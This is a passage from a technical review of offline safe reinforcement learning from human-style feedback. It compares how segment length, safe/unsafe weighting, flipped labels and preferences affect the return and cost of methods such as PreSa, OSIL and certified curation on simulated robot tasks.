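Showing longer segments also changes the amount of feedback. On the seven BulletGym tasks with results for all three lengths, PreSa's average cost was 1.05 with 32-step segments, 0.91 with 64-step segments and 0.90 with 128-step segments. Certified curation stayed within budget on eight of nine tasks with segments of 30 or 50 steps, and on seven with 10-step segments. Certificates were also less common with 10-step segments, at 10% of runs compared with 22% for 30-step segments.

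### Unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples

A strict budget leaves few safe segments to learn from. Without its weights on safe and unsafe segments, PreSa's average cost on four BulletGym tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72, as mentioned earlier, and its average return fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The harm was greatest at the strictest budget:

| Budget | With weights: return, cost | Without weights: return, cost |
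|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25, 0.46 | −0.05, 7.24 |
| 20 | 0.28, 0.21 | 0.02, 2.99 |
| 40 | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.92 |

Imbalance doesn't seem to explain the result on the drone-running task. Most segments there are safe, even at a budget of 10, yet removing the weights raised the cost from 0.33 to 4.28.

The size of the weights suggests another explanation. In BulletGym, they give the unsafe segments ten times the total weight of the safe ones. Without them, the safe segments in the drone-running task had about 1.4 times the total weight of the unsafe ones, so removing the weights took away a strong emphasis on unsafe behaviour. When Gong and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, the average cost over all eight tasks was 2.42, compared with 0.81 at ten to one.

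The best ratio seems to depend on the tasks, so a designer can't simply copy the ten-to-one ratio. In SafetyGym, for example, Gong and colleagues gave the safe segments twice the total weight of the unsafe ones. To find the best ratio, a designer has to measure the true cost of trained policies.

Haroon and Fleming varied the proportion of unsafe trajectories in nine logs by removing safe or unsafe ones, creating 198 versions. They ran certified curation's test on each version with the trajectory scores unchanged. The test issued a certificate in at most 8% of runs when even the purest selection available to it exceeded the 25% limit on unsafe trajectories. It almost always issued one when that selection was only about 5% unsafe. Haroon and Fleming did not train new policies in this experiment.

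### Wrong labels and wrong preferences

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on four tasks with randomly chosen safety labels flipped, and then with randomly chosen task preferences flipped. The table gives normalised return and cost:

| Task | Correct feedback | 30% of labels flipped | 30% of preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.29, 1.49 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| Ball, circling | 0.22, 0.03 | 0.32, 0.49 | 0.18, 0.30 |
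| Drone, running | 0.16, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.26 | 0.09, 0.26 |
| Drone, circling | 0.54, 0.72 | 0.61, 1.41 | 0.18, 0.40 |

Wrong safety labels mostly made the policies less safe. Wrong preferences mostly made them worse at the task and did little damage to safety, which is another reason to ask about safety and task performance separately. Wrong labels also raised return on three of the four tasks, so a designer who measured only return would think the policies had improved.

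Wrong labels did no harm in the drone-running task, possibly because it is the only one of the four where most segments are safe. At a budget of 10, the ball-running task has 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 2,830 safe segments labelled "safe", along with about 4,790 unsafe ones, so 63% of the "safe" labels are wrong. The figure is 68% for ball-circling and 59% for drone-circling, but only 24% for drone-running. The same error rate may therefore do more harm where safe behaviour is rare, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

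Single results in these tests are unreliable. On the drone-running task, cloning the segments labelled safe gave a cost of 5.97 with correct labels but 0.60 with 10% of them flipped. Random errors can't make labels more informative, so much of that difference must come from chance or from side effects such as a larger training set. Gong and colleagues overstate their results when they say that PreSa consistently outperforms the other methods under noise. With 30% of labels flipped on the ball-running task, PreSa had a cost of 1.49, while the method that combines safety and performance in a single label had a cost of 0.13.

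With OSIL, a different kind of error occurs when ordinary trajectories are mislabelled as non-preferred. Burnwal and colleagues tested this on one circling task by replacing up to half of the non-preferred examples with trajectories from the pool. Performance declined as the share of wrong examples grew, but OSIL still did better than the other methods when 20% were wrong. Such errors weaken the signal without reversing it. The true non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 248, compared with 130 for the pool, so a set that is half wrong would still average about 189, which is higher than the pool.

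For certified curation, Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the safety preferences. At 30%, the share of selected trajectories that were safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on the swimmer. They also simulated a judge who errs mostly when two trajectories have similar costs, by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference in cost divided by 3. This judge is wrong 27% of the time when the costs differ by 3, but only about once in 800 comparisons when they differ by 20. With this judge, the safe share fell by 33 points on the swimmer and hardly changed on the navigation tasks.

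False certificates stayed within the permitted 10% in all of these tests because the 200 trajectory labels used for certification were always correct. Errors in those labels would be more serious. For example, if the top group has 30 labelled trajectories and 30% of the group is unsafe, which is over the 25% limit, it passes its test about 3% of the time with correct labels. If the judge misses a third of the unsafe trajectories, the group appears to be 20% unsafe and passes about 26% of the time.

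Error rates like those in the tests are realistic for some kinds of judgement. For example, Dai and colleagues' language-model data show two-thirds agreement about harm. If the workers made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 21% of the time. Real mistakes may be less random than simulated ones. If every judge overlooks near misses in the car's blind spot, the overall error rate may be low, but more answers from the same judges won't correct the mistake.

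### What preferences add to labels

Haroon and Fleming also tested how well certified curation would work if it ranked trajectories without any preferences. They trained a classifier on labelled trajectories, ranked the log by its output, and cloned as large a share of the log as they had with preferences:

| Feedback | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|
| 50 trajectory labels | 11 of 15 |
| 100 trajectory labels | 12 of 15 |
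| 200 trajectory labels | 11 of 15 |
| 400 trajectory labels | 13 of 15 |
| 1,000 preferences and 200 trajectory labels | 12 of 15 |
| Preferences alone | 4 of 15 |

Adding 1,000 safety preferences to 200 labels gained just one task, which could easily be due to chance. The labels-only results also varied with the choice of trajectories to label. For example, the swimmer's cost ranged from 21 to 174 across the four amounts of labels, against a budget of 20.

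Preferences may also help by leaving all 200 labels free for certification, since a label used to train the ranking can't also provide a fair test of it. In practice, this made little difference. Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates in 9% of runs when they used 100 labels for training and 100 for certification, compared with 11% when preferences supplied the ranking. With twice as many labels and no preferences, they obtained certificates in 24% of runs.

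Comparisons may still be worthwhile because they are quicker to make. For a task with 1,000-step episodes, labelling 200 trajectories means watching 200,000 steps, while comparing 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips means watching only 60,000.

More detailed labels didn't help either. When the classifier learned from the exact cost of the same 200 trajectories instead of yes-or-no labels, policies stayed within budget on 12 tasks instead of 11, but the selections were slightly less pure on average. Haroon and Fleming suggest that so little information is enough because safety in these tasks depends on a few easily recognised features of the state. In support of this, policies still stayed within budget on ten tasks when the classifier was trained on only one in every hundred states from the labelled trajectories. For the speed-limited robots, the classifier needs little more than the robot's speed.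 Tasks with subtler dangers could need many more labels, and comparisons might then be more useful.

In a smaller test, Gong and colleagues removed the safety preferences from their adapted version of Safe RLHF, which normally learns costs from both safety preferences and safety labels. Its cost fell from 1.65 to 1.52 on the ball-running task but rose from 0.87 to 1.19 on the drone-circling task. Dai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from preferences in language models, where removing them led to much more harm.

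### Findings from changing the feedback

Every result in this table comes from simulated tasks, and nearly all the feedback was simulated too. "Few tasks" marks results from four tasks or fewer.

| Change in the feedback | Method | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs won by unsafe segments | PreSa | Return fell from 0.41 to 0.05; cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 | Eight tasks; cause uncertain |
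| Use a log without violations | PROCO | Over 400% better safety with a cost function written by a language model | Needs a description of the danger and the task reward |
| Increase pairs from 100 to 10,000 | PreSa | Cost fell from 2.01 to 0.81; return unchanged | Eight tasks |
| Cut non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5 | OSIL | Gradual decline in performance | Few tasks (one) |
| Use fewer or worse demonstrations | DexDICE | Performance held up | DSRL tasks only |
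| Remove the weights on safe and unsafe segments | PreSa | Cost rose from 0.29 to 3.72 | Few tasks (four) |
| Flip 30% of safety labels | PreSa | Average cost rose from 0.29 to 0.91 | Few tasks (four) |
| Flip 30% of task preferences | PreSa | Average return fell from 0.28 to 0.16; cost stayed low | Few tasks (four) |
| Mislabel up to half of the non-preferred trajectories | OSIL | Gradual decline in performance | Few tasks (one) |
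| Flip 30% of safety preferences | Certified curation | Selections less pure; false certificates within 10% | Certification labels always correct; policy cost not measured |
| Add 1,000 safety preferences to 200 labels | Certified curation | Tasks within budget rose from 11 to 12 | Fifteen tasks; difference within chance |
| Replace the 200 labels with preferences | Certified curation | Tasks within budget fell from 12 to 4 | Fifteen tasks |
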